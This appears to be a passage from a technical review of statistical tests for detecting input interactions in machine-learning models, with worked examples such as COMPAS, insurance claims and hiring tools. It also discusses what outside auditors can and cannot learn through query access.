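In simulations with random forests and independent inputs, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%. Between 200 and 300 records were enough to detect a strong interaction 80% of the time. With dependent inputs, the test needed 250 to 400 records, and the false-alarm rate rose slightly above 5% when the test covered several inputs at once.

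The meaning of a significant result depends on the number of test records. A trained model is almost never exactly additive, and the proof assumes that the gap between f and g shrinks quickly enough when there is no interaction. Welchowski and Edelmann expect this to hold if the training set grows faster than the test set. For a fixed model, the gap doesn't shrink. An interaction whose standard deviation is 2% of that of the predictions gives a test statistic of roughly 0.01√n for n records. The statistic therefore passes the usual cutoff of 1.96 at about 38,000 records, even if the interaction came from noise in the training data. With that many records, a significant result shows only that this function contains an interaction.

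Correlated inputs can also hide an interaction from this test. Suppose 60% of applicants have neither a home nor a guarantor, 10% have only a home, 10% have only a guarantor and 20% have both. If their scores are 10, 12, 12.65 and 10.65 respectively, the mixed difference is −4. Yet f and g both have a variance of 0.83, because the interaction is negatively correlated with the main effects, which cancels the variance it adds.

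A variant of the test checks whether f predicts recorded outcomes better than g does. Welchowski and Edelmann applied both versions to a boosted-tree model of Boston house prices. The basic test found interactions for six inputs, including the local tax rate and the pupil–teacher ratio. Together, the interactions of those six inputs reduced the squared prediction error by 5.5% (p = 0.016). This is better evidence about the housing market than the basic test gives, because an interaction that came only from noise would not improve predictions on new records.

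### A grid test for random forests

To find out whether a retrained model would contain the same interaction, the tester needs to know how much the predictions vary between training samples. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (Mentch and Hooker, 2014) shows how to estimate this variation from the trees of a single forest.

The test evaluates the forest on a grid of values for the two inputs. For the prediction F in row i and column j, it calculates

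rᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − (row average) − (column average) + (grid average).

These remainders are all zero if the forest is additive on the grid. On a grid of two values by two, each one is a quarter of the mixed difference, with a plus or minus sign. The test then divides the squared mixed difference by its variance. A larger grid gives several remainders that vary together, so the statistic is

rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of remainders and Σ their covariance matrix, inverted within the space of possible remainders. With four values of each input, there are nine independent remainders. The test rejects additivity at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 16.92, the cutoff from a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

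If the function has other inputs, the tester repeats the grid in several contexts and calculates the remainders separately in each. This tests whether the two inputs interact with each other, even if they also interact with the other inputs.

The method assumes that each tree is trained on a random subsample of the data and that the subsample size grows slowly enough as the dataset grows. The forest's predictions are then approximately normally distributed. To estimate their variance, Mentch and Hooker build groups of trees whose subsamples share one training record, and measure how much the average prediction varies between groups. This requires no extra trees, but the tester must have built the forest in this way or have access to its individual trees.

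The grid points should lie near the data to limit extrapolation, but not on the training records, where fully grown trees fit the noise and can create artificial interactions. They should also stay away from the edges of the input range, where local averages are biased.

In the simplest simulation, the true function was x₁ + x₂, with or without x₁x₂ added. With 250 records, the forest test found the interaction 95.4% of the time when it was present and gave a false alarm 6.5% of the time when it was absent. For a standard test in a linear model that contained the correct product term, the rates were 100% and 5.6%. The forest test therefore did almost as well, even though it didn't require specifying the form of the interaction in advance, but the noise in this simulation was very small.

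More noise made a large difference. The table shows how often the test reported an interaction between x₁ and x₂ in 1,000 simulations of 500 records each. The inputs ran from 0 to 1:

| Function and grid | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, 16 points | 8.5% | 70.2% | 100% |
| x₁x₂, 100 points | 30.5% | 92.7% | 100% |
| x₁x₂x₃, 27 points | 0.1% | 0.7% | 94.8% |
| x₁x₂x₃, 125 points | 0.2% | 2.8% | 99.8% |
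| x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, 27 points | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, 125 points | 0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The noise figures are standard deviations. In the last two rows, x₁ and x₂ don't interact, so every reported interaction is a false alarm. The test is conservative because small forests tend to overestimate the variance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against an interaction when the data are noisy. At the middle noise level, the test on 27 points missed the interaction in x₁x₂x₃ more than 99% of the time.

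Larger grids can detect more interactions, but they make the covariance matrix hard to estimate. *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, a 2021 review, describes this instability as a problem for all tests of this kind. For the grids of 100 and 125 points, Mentch and Hooker project the remainders onto a few random directions, calculate a p-value, repeat this many times and average the p-values. With 1,000 repeats, they reject additivity if the average is below 0.485. That cutoff is based on the p-values being nearly independent, although they all come from the same forest. The main evidence for the cutoff is that the false alarm rate stayed below 7% in the simulations above and in those for six other functions without the tested interaction.

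Mentch and Hooker also applied the test to changes in the population of the Wood Thrush, a North American songbird. Researchers had suspected that mercury and acid deposition interact. The statistic was 41.0, above the cutoff of 21.0, which supported their suspicion. But the test only concerns the average forest over possible training samples. If all such forests make the same error, as the three-leaf trees did, the test can indicate an interaction that the source doesn't have.

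### Why 100 refits cannot test 1,225 pairs

A function of 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs of inputs. If no pair interacts and a tester checks each one at the 5% level, about 61 will appear to interact. Testers usually address this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are not real under the stated definition.

Gao and Sun use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which works even when the tests depend on one another, as they do when all the pairs come from the same model. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

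0.05 × k / (m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

It then reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values. For 1,225 pairs, c is about 7.7.

Friedman and Popescu's test for the H-statistic simulates outcomes from an additive model, trains a new flexible model on them and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this B times. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of refits whose statistic is at least as large as the original. With 100 refits, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099.

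For k = 1,225, the procedure's largest threshold is 0.05/7.7 = 0.0065, so it would report no pairs even if every pair beat all 100 refits. Reporting three pairs requires p-values of about 0.000016, which takes roughly 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun estimate that this would take five days on one graphics processor, at seven seconds per refit. In their 440 runs with 100 refits, the corrected test never reported a pair.

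Refitting can also fail for a single pair. Sorokina and colleagues tried Friedman and Popescu's test on five noise-free datasets from the additive function x₁² + x₂², with 50 simulated comparisons for each. In three of the five, the score was more than three standard deviations from the average of the simulated scores.

### Replication in a second model with LENS

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, avoids mass refitting by training just two models. It works as follows:

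1. Divide the data into three parts. Train a discovery model on one part and a confirmation model on another, using the same learning method. Keep the remaining part for evaluation.
2. For each pair, calculate the discovery model's partial dependence remainder on a grid, as in the ranking step. This gives a table of the interaction.
3. For each evaluation record, make the same kind of table with the confirmation model, and measure how much of the discovery pattern it contains.
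4. Average these measurements to get the replication ratio.
5. Keep the pair if the reproduced interaction is significantly stronger than a set floor, after one Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

If r_D and r_C are the two models' interaction tables, the replication ratio is

θ = Σ r_D r_C / Σ r_D²,

where the sums run over the cells, weighted by how common the input values are. The ratio is 1 if the tables are identical and 0.5 if the confirmation table has the same pattern at half the strength. If the second model has an equally strong interaction in different cells, the ratio can be 0. Because the two training samples are independent, patterns that come from chance cancel on average.

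The strength of an interaction is the root mean square of its table. Multiplying the discovery strength by the replication ratio gives the reproduced strength, which must exceed all three of the following:

- a quarter of the pair's own discovery strength;
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

A high ratio alone doesn't show that an interaction is real, because both models may contain the same negligible error. On an additive function of 50 inputs, neural networks reproduced one another's errors so closely that LENS without the 2% floor reported 403 false pairs on average. The reproduced interaction for a typical false pair was only 0.16% of the predictions' standard deviation, and LENS reported no false pairs with the floor.

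Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies. The models predicted the logarithm of the claim rate from nine inputs, which form 36 pairs. The table shows two pairs from the first of five random divisions of the data:

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by strength in the discovery model | 1st | 5th |
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
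| Replication ratio | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.0019 |
| Strength required | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Decision | Keep | Reject |

For both pairs, the required strength is a quarter of the discovery strength, because the other two limits, 0.010 and 0.012, are lower. With 179,000 evaluation records, the standard error for age and brand is 0.0002, so neither decision is close.

The interaction of age and brand comes mostly from new cars of one brand, labeled B12. The discovery model predicts 2.3 times as many claims for these cars as the main effects alone would, and the confirmation model reproduces most of this difference. The same pattern appears in the records, where new B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

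For vehicle age and region, both models adjust the claim rate of new cars separately in each region, and by similar amounts. But they mostly raise and lower it in different regions. Each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region to learn from. A tester who kept the five strongest pairs from the discovery model would have reported this interaction.

Over all five divisions, the average ratio was 90% for age and brand and 10% for age and region. LENS kept age and brand every time and never kept age and region. On average it kept 12 of the 36 pairs, and adding those to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. The improvement is on separate test records, which suggests that most of these interactions exist in the claims data as well as in the models.

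The results were less stable on two credit datasets with 253 pairs each. LENS kept an average of 2 pairs on one and 5 on the other, and which pairs it kept varied greatly with how the data was divided. Gao and Sun attribute this to weak interactions. Each of the two models also uses only a third of the data, which makes weak interactions harder to confirm.

In LENS, the floor affects the results much more than the significance level does. Raising the level from 1% to 20% didn't change the result of any simulation. On additive functions, halving the floor from 2% to 1% increased the share of runs with false reports from 6% to about a third with XGBoost, and from 7% to 45% with neural networks. A tester should therefore write down the smallest interaction that matters before the first query, and use it as the floor.

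### Barring a model from using the interaction

Sorokina and colleagues test more directly whether the interaction exists in the process that generated the data. They train one model without restrictions and another that can't contain the interaction, then compare their errors on new records. If the interaction exists and matters for prediction, the restricted model should have larger errors.

The restricted model must be as good as the unrestricted one in every way except its ability to represent the interaction. Suppose someone restricts a single decision tree by preventing it from using input B on any branch that already uses A. If A is more important, the tree will probably split on A first and then be unable to use B at all. Its predictions will get worse even if A and B have purely additive effects, and the test will detect an interaction that doesn't exist.

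The Additive Groves method avoids this by adding up several trees, each trained on what the others fail to predict. To keep the model from including an interaction between A and B, it prevents any single tree from using both. At each step it trains one tree without A and another without B, and keeps the better one. The model can still use both inputs, in different trees. To reduce random variation, the method averages 100 such sums of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training records.

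The interaction score is the restricted model's error minus the free model's error, with both divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Sorokina and colleagues train the free model ten times with different random seeds and report an interaction if the score exceeds three standard deviations of the free model's error across those ten runs.

They tested the method on Hooker's ten-input function, with 1,000 records each for training, validation and testing. A preliminary step removed x₆, which has no effect, and x₈, which has almost none. That left 28 pairs, of which eight interact:

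| Pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, x₁ and x₃, x₂ and x₃, x₂ and x₇, x₇ and x₉ | Clearly detected |
| x₉ and x₁₀ | Barely above the threshold |
| x₃ and x₅, x₇ and x₁₀ | Missed |
| The 20 pairs that don't interact | No false alarms |

By the variance shares calculated earlier, the weakest interaction that the method found accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, and the two it missed account for about 0.1% and 0.06%. A further test correctly found the three-way interaction of x₁, x₂ and x₃. When Sorokina and colleagues added noise half as strong as the signal, the preliminary step kept only five inputs. It removed x₉, so the method could no longer find a pair involving x₉ that it had clearly detected without noise.

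In counts of House Finches in the northeastern United States, the two strongest results were three-way interactions. One was between latitude, longitude and elevation, which is unsurprising because together they describe a place. The other was between year, latitude and longitude, and the spread of the eye disease described at the start explains it. This independent explanation makes the finding more convincing than the score alone would.

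The three-standard-deviation rule works for a few dozen pairs but doesn't adjust for testing more. If the errors are normally distributed and the restricted model's error varies as much as the free model's, comparing one restricted run with the average of ten free runs gives a false alarm just under 1% of the time. The expected number of false alarms is about 0.3 in 28 pairs, but 11 or 12 in 1,225. The ten runs also share the same records, so their spread doesn't show how much the result would change with new data.

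### Valid p-values after fitting an additive model

You can also test the source by fitting an additive model to recorded outcomes and checking whether adding a product such as x₁x₂ improves it. An ordinary p-value for the product is often misleading, because the same data were already used to choose the main effects in the model. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this.

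One method adds a small amount of random noise when choosing the main effects. Because the distribution of this noise is known, the method can calculate how the estimated interaction would be distributed among datasets that led to the same choice. It then calculates the p-value from the distribution of the estimated interaction.

A simpler solution is to choose the main effects with one part of the data and test the interactions with the rest. Huang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 200 records and 20 inputs. The split version used 180 records to choose the main effects. The remaining 20 gave much wider confidence intervals and were sometimes too few to calculate a p-value. The new method used all 200 records for the test, and its p-values were valid in every setting. The ordinary p-values were misleading in most settings but worked when the inputs were independent.

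Huang and colleagues also tried the method on arrival delays for 7,358 flights from New York's JFK airport. They searched for interactions in 735 flights and used the rest to check the results. At a 10% significance level, the ordinary method reported 10 interactions, of which the remaining flights confirmed 4. The corrected method reported 13, of which the remaining flights confirmed 8. It also did better on average when they repeated the experiment with 500 random samples.

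Five of the 13 interactions were not confirmed, even though the p-values were valid. A 10% level limits how often the test reports a pair that doesn't interact, but it doesn't limit the share of reported pairs that are false. If most pairs don't interact, that share can be large, so a tester still needs to correct for multiple testing. The method also tests only products of two inputs, so it can miss interactions of other shapes.

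### Error rates of LENS, DIAMOND, iLOCO and the refitted H-statistic

Gao and Sun compared LENS with several other methods on functions whose interactions they knew. Two of these take different approaches from those above.

DIAMOND, the method in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), adds a fake copy of every input, called a knockoff. Knockoffs have the same correlations as the real inputs but contain no further information about the outcome. DIAMOND trains a model on both the real and fake inputs, scores pairs of inputs for interaction and removes the main effects from the scores. Pairs that contain a fake input show how high a score can be by chance, which gives an estimate of the false discovery rate. The tester needs the training data and a good model of how all the inputs vary together.

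*iLOCO* (2025) measures how much the prediction error rises when a model loses input i, input j or both. The score is

(increase without i) + (increase without j) − (increase without both).

If two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, removing either one from x₁x₂ raises the squared error by 1, and so does removing both, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For x₁ + x₂, the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the inputs in x₁ + x₂ are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, each can largely replace the other, and the score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42 even though the inputs don't interact. *iLOCO* provides confidence intervals for the score but leaves correlated inputs and large numbers of pairs to later work.

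The table shows the averages over 20 runs with 20,000 records and 50 inputs. The additive function had no interactions, and another function had three. DIAMOND aimed for a false discovery rate of 20% and the other methods for 5%:

| Method | Model | Additive function: runs with a false report | Three interactions: share of reports that were false | Three interactions: share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
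| LENS | XGBoost | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| LENS | Neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 65% | 14% | 93% |
| iLOCO, separate refits | XGBoost | 45% | 98% | 100% |
| iLOCO, small random subsets | Trees | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| H-statistic with 100 refits | XGBoost | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The H-statistic could not detect any interactions unless Gao and Sun assumed that its scores under no interaction follow a normal distribution, which allows p-values below 1/101. For the function with three interactions, this produced 74 detected pairs on average. Most of the false positives paired two irrelevant inputs, as in the earlier ranking comparison.

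The refitting version of iLOCO reported 399 pairs. Its score compares four separately trained models, and small differences between them can look like an interaction even when both inputs are irrelevant. In 96% of DIAMOND's false reports on additive functions with XGBoost, both inputs had real main effects. The trained model had fit a small part of those effects as an interaction between the two inputs. DIAMOND couldn't use the fake inputs to estimate how often this happens, because they have no main effects.

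On ten benchmark functions with 30 inputs, LENS made no false reports. With DIAMOND, 7% of reports were false with XGBoost and 10% with a neural network, both well within its target. LENS found 62% of the true pairs with XGBoost and 66% with the neural network, while DIAMOND found 31% and 29%. Among interactions above 2% of the function's standard deviation, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all of them with the neural network, while DIAMOND found less than half. That cutoff matches LENS's own floor, but LENS also found about twice as many as DIAMOND when Gao and Sun lowered the cutoff to 1%.

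Gao and Sun designed both LENS and the comparison, and LENS was the only method that required a minimum strength to report an interaction. Part of its advantage on additive functions comes from ignoring weak interactions that the trained models do contain. The second model also helps. When Gao and Sun kept the minimum strength but used only the discovery model with XGBoost, half of the pairs reported for the function with three interactions were false, compared with 1% with both models.

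### When a test reports a proxy

A proxy can turn one interaction into several. Gao and Sun tested this with a function in which two inputs interact and each has a noisy copy, with a correlation of 0.9. The copies have no effect of their own, so any pair that contains one is false:

| Method | Model | Share of reports that were false | Runs that found the true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 67% | 100% |
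| LENS | Neural network | 3% | 100% |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 35% | 55% |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 12% | 20% |
| iLOCO, separate refits | XGBoost | 99% | 85% |
| iLOCO, small random subsets | Trees | 100% | 100% |
| H-statistic with 100 refits | XGBoost | 99% | 100% |

In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, LENS reported three pairs: the true one and two false ones that each contained a copy. XGBoost used the copies in place of the originals in some of its trees, and did so again when trained on new data, so the false pairs were not due to chance. The reproduced interactions were about a seventh as strong as the true one. LENS correctly identified them as interactions that a retrained model would learn again, but they don't exist in the source.

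Raising the floor from 2% to 10% of the predictions' standard deviation is a poor solution. It removed nearly all the false pairs, but on the benchmark functions it also lost 84% of the true interactions above 2%. Using a different learning method may help more, since the neural network rarely relied on the copies. If an interaction appears with one method but not another, the tester has reason to suspect a proxy, although the other method may have failed to learn a real interaction.

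Additive Groves tends to make the opposite mistake and miss real interactions. When the method bars two inputs from interacting, the restricted model can replace one of them with another input that duplicates it, so its error hardly rises. Sorokina and colleagues therefore remove redundant inputs first. But when two inputs are almost interchangeable, which one remains depends on the order in which the procedure tries to remove them, so the test may attribute the interaction to the wrong one. It is safer to name both inputs in the report and state that the data are not enough to determine which one interacts.

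## What the tests tell an outside examiner, and what they cannot

Auditors, regulators and researchers outside a company often have only query access to its system. With that access they can prove that two inputs interact. They can't prove that the inputs never interact, though they can put an upper bound on how often it happens.

### What a positive result proves

If even one mixed difference is too large to come from noise or rounding, the system is not additive in those two inputs on the chosen output scale, whatever is inside it. Anyone with access to the same version can check the result by repeating the queries.

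An examiner can use this to find out whether a protected trait, such as sex or race, changes how much another input counts. Suppose a hiring tool gives otherwise identical applicants these chances of an interview:

| | Short career | Long career |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 60% |
| Man | 30% | 70% |

The mixed difference is 70 − 30 − 60 + 40 = 20 percentage points. A long career adds 40 points for men and 20 for women. Because women do better than men with a short career and worse with a long one, no increasing transformation of the output can remove the interaction.

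A comparison of group averages can miss this completely. If the four percentages apply to everyone and half of each sex has a long career, men and women both have a 50% chance of an interview. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the audits must at least compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. They don't have to separate results by career length, so the required comparison by sex would show no difference in this example.

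An examiner can also mistake the absence of an interaction for equal treatment. A tool that takes 10 percentage points off every woman's chance treats women worse, but its mixed difference for sex and career length is zero. An examiner looking for discrimination therefore needs the trait's main effect as well as its interactions.

### Audits from recorded scores

Sometimes an examiner can't send queries at all and has only a file of past cases with their scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for this situation, with Giles Hooker as one of the four authors. It relies on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another:

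1. Train a readable model, made of a curve for each input and optionally a table for each pair, to predict the black box's scores.
2. Train a second model of the same kind on the same records to predict what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted.
3. Compare the two models' curves for each input, with confidence intervals for the difference.

The comparison separates an input's effect on the prediction from its relationship with the outcome. Neither shows how the outcome would change if someone changed the input in real life. For example, raising an applicant's income in a query may raise the score, but that doesn't show whether a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

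Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a simple formula that used three inputs, with weights of 3, 1 and 1, to estimate the risk that a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. The imitation recovered those weights and gave the other inputs a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used only eight of the 16 inputs in the file, and the imitation gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

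They then examined COMPAS, a score that predicts the risk of reoffending. Prior offenses had similar effects on the scores and the actual outcomes, but race and gender did not. The imitation gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and white people a lower one. It also overstated the risk for women and understated it for men. The imitation predicted low risk at ages 18 and 19, although risk in the outcomes appeared to be highest at those ages.

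Interactions may explain the result for young people. When Tan and colleagues added pairs of features to their model, they found that very young age interacted strongly with gender, the degree of the charge and length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent these interactions well, it may compensate by giving very young people lower scores overall. Tan and colleagues offer this as one of several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20.

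The COMPAS findings are also weaker because the imitation was poor. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of four kinds of model trained to imitate each score:

| Score and range | Straight lines | Curves | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

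An error of 2 points on a ten-point scale is large, and no kind of model did better. One likely reason is that the file lacks inputs that COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues checked whether the imitation and the outcome model made large errors on the same records, as they should if both lack the same useful input. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. The racial difference in the scores could therefore come partly from a missing input that is correlated with race.

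For the Chicago score, adding pairs reduced the squared error by 8%, and a random forest reduced it by 34%. The score may contain interactions among three or more inputs, although the forest may also have fitted the single-input effects better.

In data from Lending Club, an online lender, the method found an interaction between home ownership and the year of the loan. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than from 2009 on. This interaction was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the outcomes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its model slowly as conditions changed. They had also transformed the scores to match the scale of the outcomes, and a curved transformation can create or remove interactions.

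When a system has interactions, the curve for a single input depends on the method used to produce it. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) shows that partial dependence, Shapley scores, gradients and distillation each divide an interaction among the inputs differently. Distilled curves were generally the most accurate additive summary. An examiner who publishes a curve for a protected trait should say which method produced it.

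### What a null result is worth

Suppose that two inputs interact in one context in 10,000. A random context then misses the interaction with probability 0.9999, and n independent contexts all miss it with probability 0.9999ⁿ. More generally, if the interaction is active in a share p of contexts, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

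For one context in 10,000, this gives 29,956 contexts, or about 120,000 queries.

The same calculation turns a null result into a limit. If n random contexts show no interaction, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it is active in at most about 3/n of all contexts:

| Contexts with no interaction found | Queries | Upper limit on share of contexts | Out of a million applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
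| 100 | 400 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 120,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit applies only to the population that supplied the contexts, the input values tested, and interactions large enough to detect. It doesn't restrict how large an interaction can be, so the remaining 100 applicants could have an enormous interaction.

Noise increases the number of queries the test needs. If the examiner detects the interaction in only 80% of the contexts where it is active, the test needs about 37,400 contexts instead of 30,000. And if 5% of inactive contexts look active by chance, 30,000 contexts produce about 1,500 false alarms. The examiner should retest every context that looks active, using new queries, and count only the results of the second test.

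Testing many pairs also takes more contexts. For the limits on all 190 pairs of 20 inputs to hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes ln(190/0.05), or about 8.2. A limit of one in 10,000 then takes about 82,000 contexts, although the same contexts can be used for every pair.

A good guess about where to look can save most of this work. Suppose applicants under 21 make up 1% of the file, and the interaction is active for 1% of them and for no one else. Only one applicant in 10,000 overall has the interaction, but testing 299 random contexts from the under-21 group gives a 95% chance of finding it.

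An examiner can also limit how far the system is from having no interaction. Bogdanov and Wang (2020), in *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions*, study mixed differences in which the context and both values of each input are random. Let δ be the smallest error that any function without the interaction can achieve, and let ‖D‖ be the size of the mixed difference measured in the same way. For independent inputs, they prove that

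δ ≤ ‖D‖ ≤ 4δ.

For example, if the average absolute mixed difference is 0.004, the best function without the interaction has an average absolute error between 0.001 and 0.004. For squared errors, the relation is exact. The best function's mean squared error is a quarter of the mean squared mixed difference, which is why the four-query estimator includes a factor of a quarter.

The left-hand inequality follows from the earlier sum with fixed reference values, f(a,b′) + f(a′,b) − f(a′,b′), whose error is exactly the mixed difference. The average error over random reference values is ‖D‖, so at least one choice of reference values gives an error of at most ‖D‖.

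This also works if the error is the share of inputs on which two functions differ by more than a set tolerance, such as 0.05. If 30,000 random draws give no mixed difference above 0.05, the examiner can report with 95% confidence that some function without the interaction matches the system to within 0.05 on all but one in 10,000 inputs. The starting points can be real records with correlated inputs, as long as the reference values come from separately drawn records.

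### What queries leave unknown

A neural network, a lookup table and a rule applied after the model can all give the same outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that query access doesn't let an examiner study input and output filters separately from the rest of a system. If a chatbot refuses a request only when two phrases appear together, the interaction may come from a filter, in which case retraining the model wouldn't remove it.

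Queries also can't reveal intent, which often matters to culpability under US law. Cen and Alur give an example of what internal records can add. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An examiner testing the feed could have detected the amplification, but not the weights or the reasons for choosing them.

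The examiner can't control some inputs. A lender may add a credit record after receiving an application, and a chatbot may use stored information about its user. If such an input stays the same throughout a test, the examiner can't discover what it interacts with, and will miss any interaction between other inputs that appears only when it has a different value. The trait of interest may also not be an input. Tan and colleagues warn that leaving race out of a credit model doesn't prevent racial bias, because the model can learn the bias from correlated inputs such as income and education. The examiner can vary those inputs, but the results will describe their effects rather than the effect of race.

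The tested system may also differ in its version, settings or filters from the one that makes real decisions. To check, the examiner can collect past decisions from the people who received them and send the same inputs to the test system. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the examiner can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such decisions would match. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests could make a system respond differently to them than to real cases.

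### Why feature scores can't replace direct queries

SHAP scores and Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among the inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these scores can be no better than guessing for finding out how a model responds to a change in an input, so an examiner cannot count on them to save queries.

Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, for an additive function, each input gets the score it would get from its own part alone.

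Suppose a lender's model has income as its only input, and gives a loan score of 20 for incomes above £30,000 and 10 for all others. If half of applicants earn more than £30,000, the average loan score is 15, so an applicant who earns £50,000 gets a SHAP score of 5 for income. But earning £5,000 more or less wouldn't change this applicant's loan score. Another model could have the same average and also give this applicant 20, but have loan scores that rise steadily with income around £50,000. The SHAP score would still be 5, so the examiner can't tell from it which model the lender uses.

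Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for almost any behavior an examiner might want to tell apart, if the models can be moderately complex. Any test based only on the scores must then satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior when it is present, and specificity the chance of giving no false alarm when it is absent, both for the least favorable model. A coin toss does equally well.

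The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

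The same paper offers a way out, which is to ask the model directly. Suppose that a feature either has no effect within a distance δ of its current value or changes the output by at least ε somewhere in that range. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, n random queries detect the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never give a false alarm. This is the rare-context formula with 2ε/(Lδ) in place of p. For L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for a chance above 90%. A mixed difference is also a direct query about the behavior of interest, so the theorem on scores doesn't apply to it.

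An examiner may need to know something about the model before its SHAP scores are useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. They prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the model is a sum of such trees that each use only one input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample with leaves too small to change the SHAP scores. SHAP becomes informative if the examiner knows that the tree has at most K levels, and therefore at most 2ᴷ leaves.

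By this standard, four queries to an arbitrarily complex function of continuous inputs are not informative either, because the function could take any value at other inputs. But they do test whether the function is additive in that pair, and a nonzero result proves that it is not.

Correlated inputs also cause a problem when an examiner ranks inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. The examiner can report two near-duplicates as a tie instead of forcing an order.

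Providers sometimes supply their own explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that checking them for consistency can take an enormous number of queries when there are many inputs. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, but not the worst-case number. It makes sense to use a provider's explanations to choose which pairs to test, and to base the finding on the test.

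### The access that examiners get

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often depend on queries while internal teams may see everything, and that companies are becoming less open about their models and data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access to the most advanced systems is still at the developer's discretion. It lists some cases of deeper access, including pre-release tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

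Outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks to test a model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The UK institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The form of the output can matter as much as the time available for an interaction test. If a language model returns probabilities, 30,000 contexts take 120,000 queries, or about 33 hours at one query per second. If it returns only text, and the examiner collects 100 replies per cell as in the earlier log-odds example, the same test takes 12 million queries, or about 139 days. Charnock and colleagues class access to log-probabilities as "grey-box", a level above plain queries. They also warn that rate limits may prevent statistically significant results.

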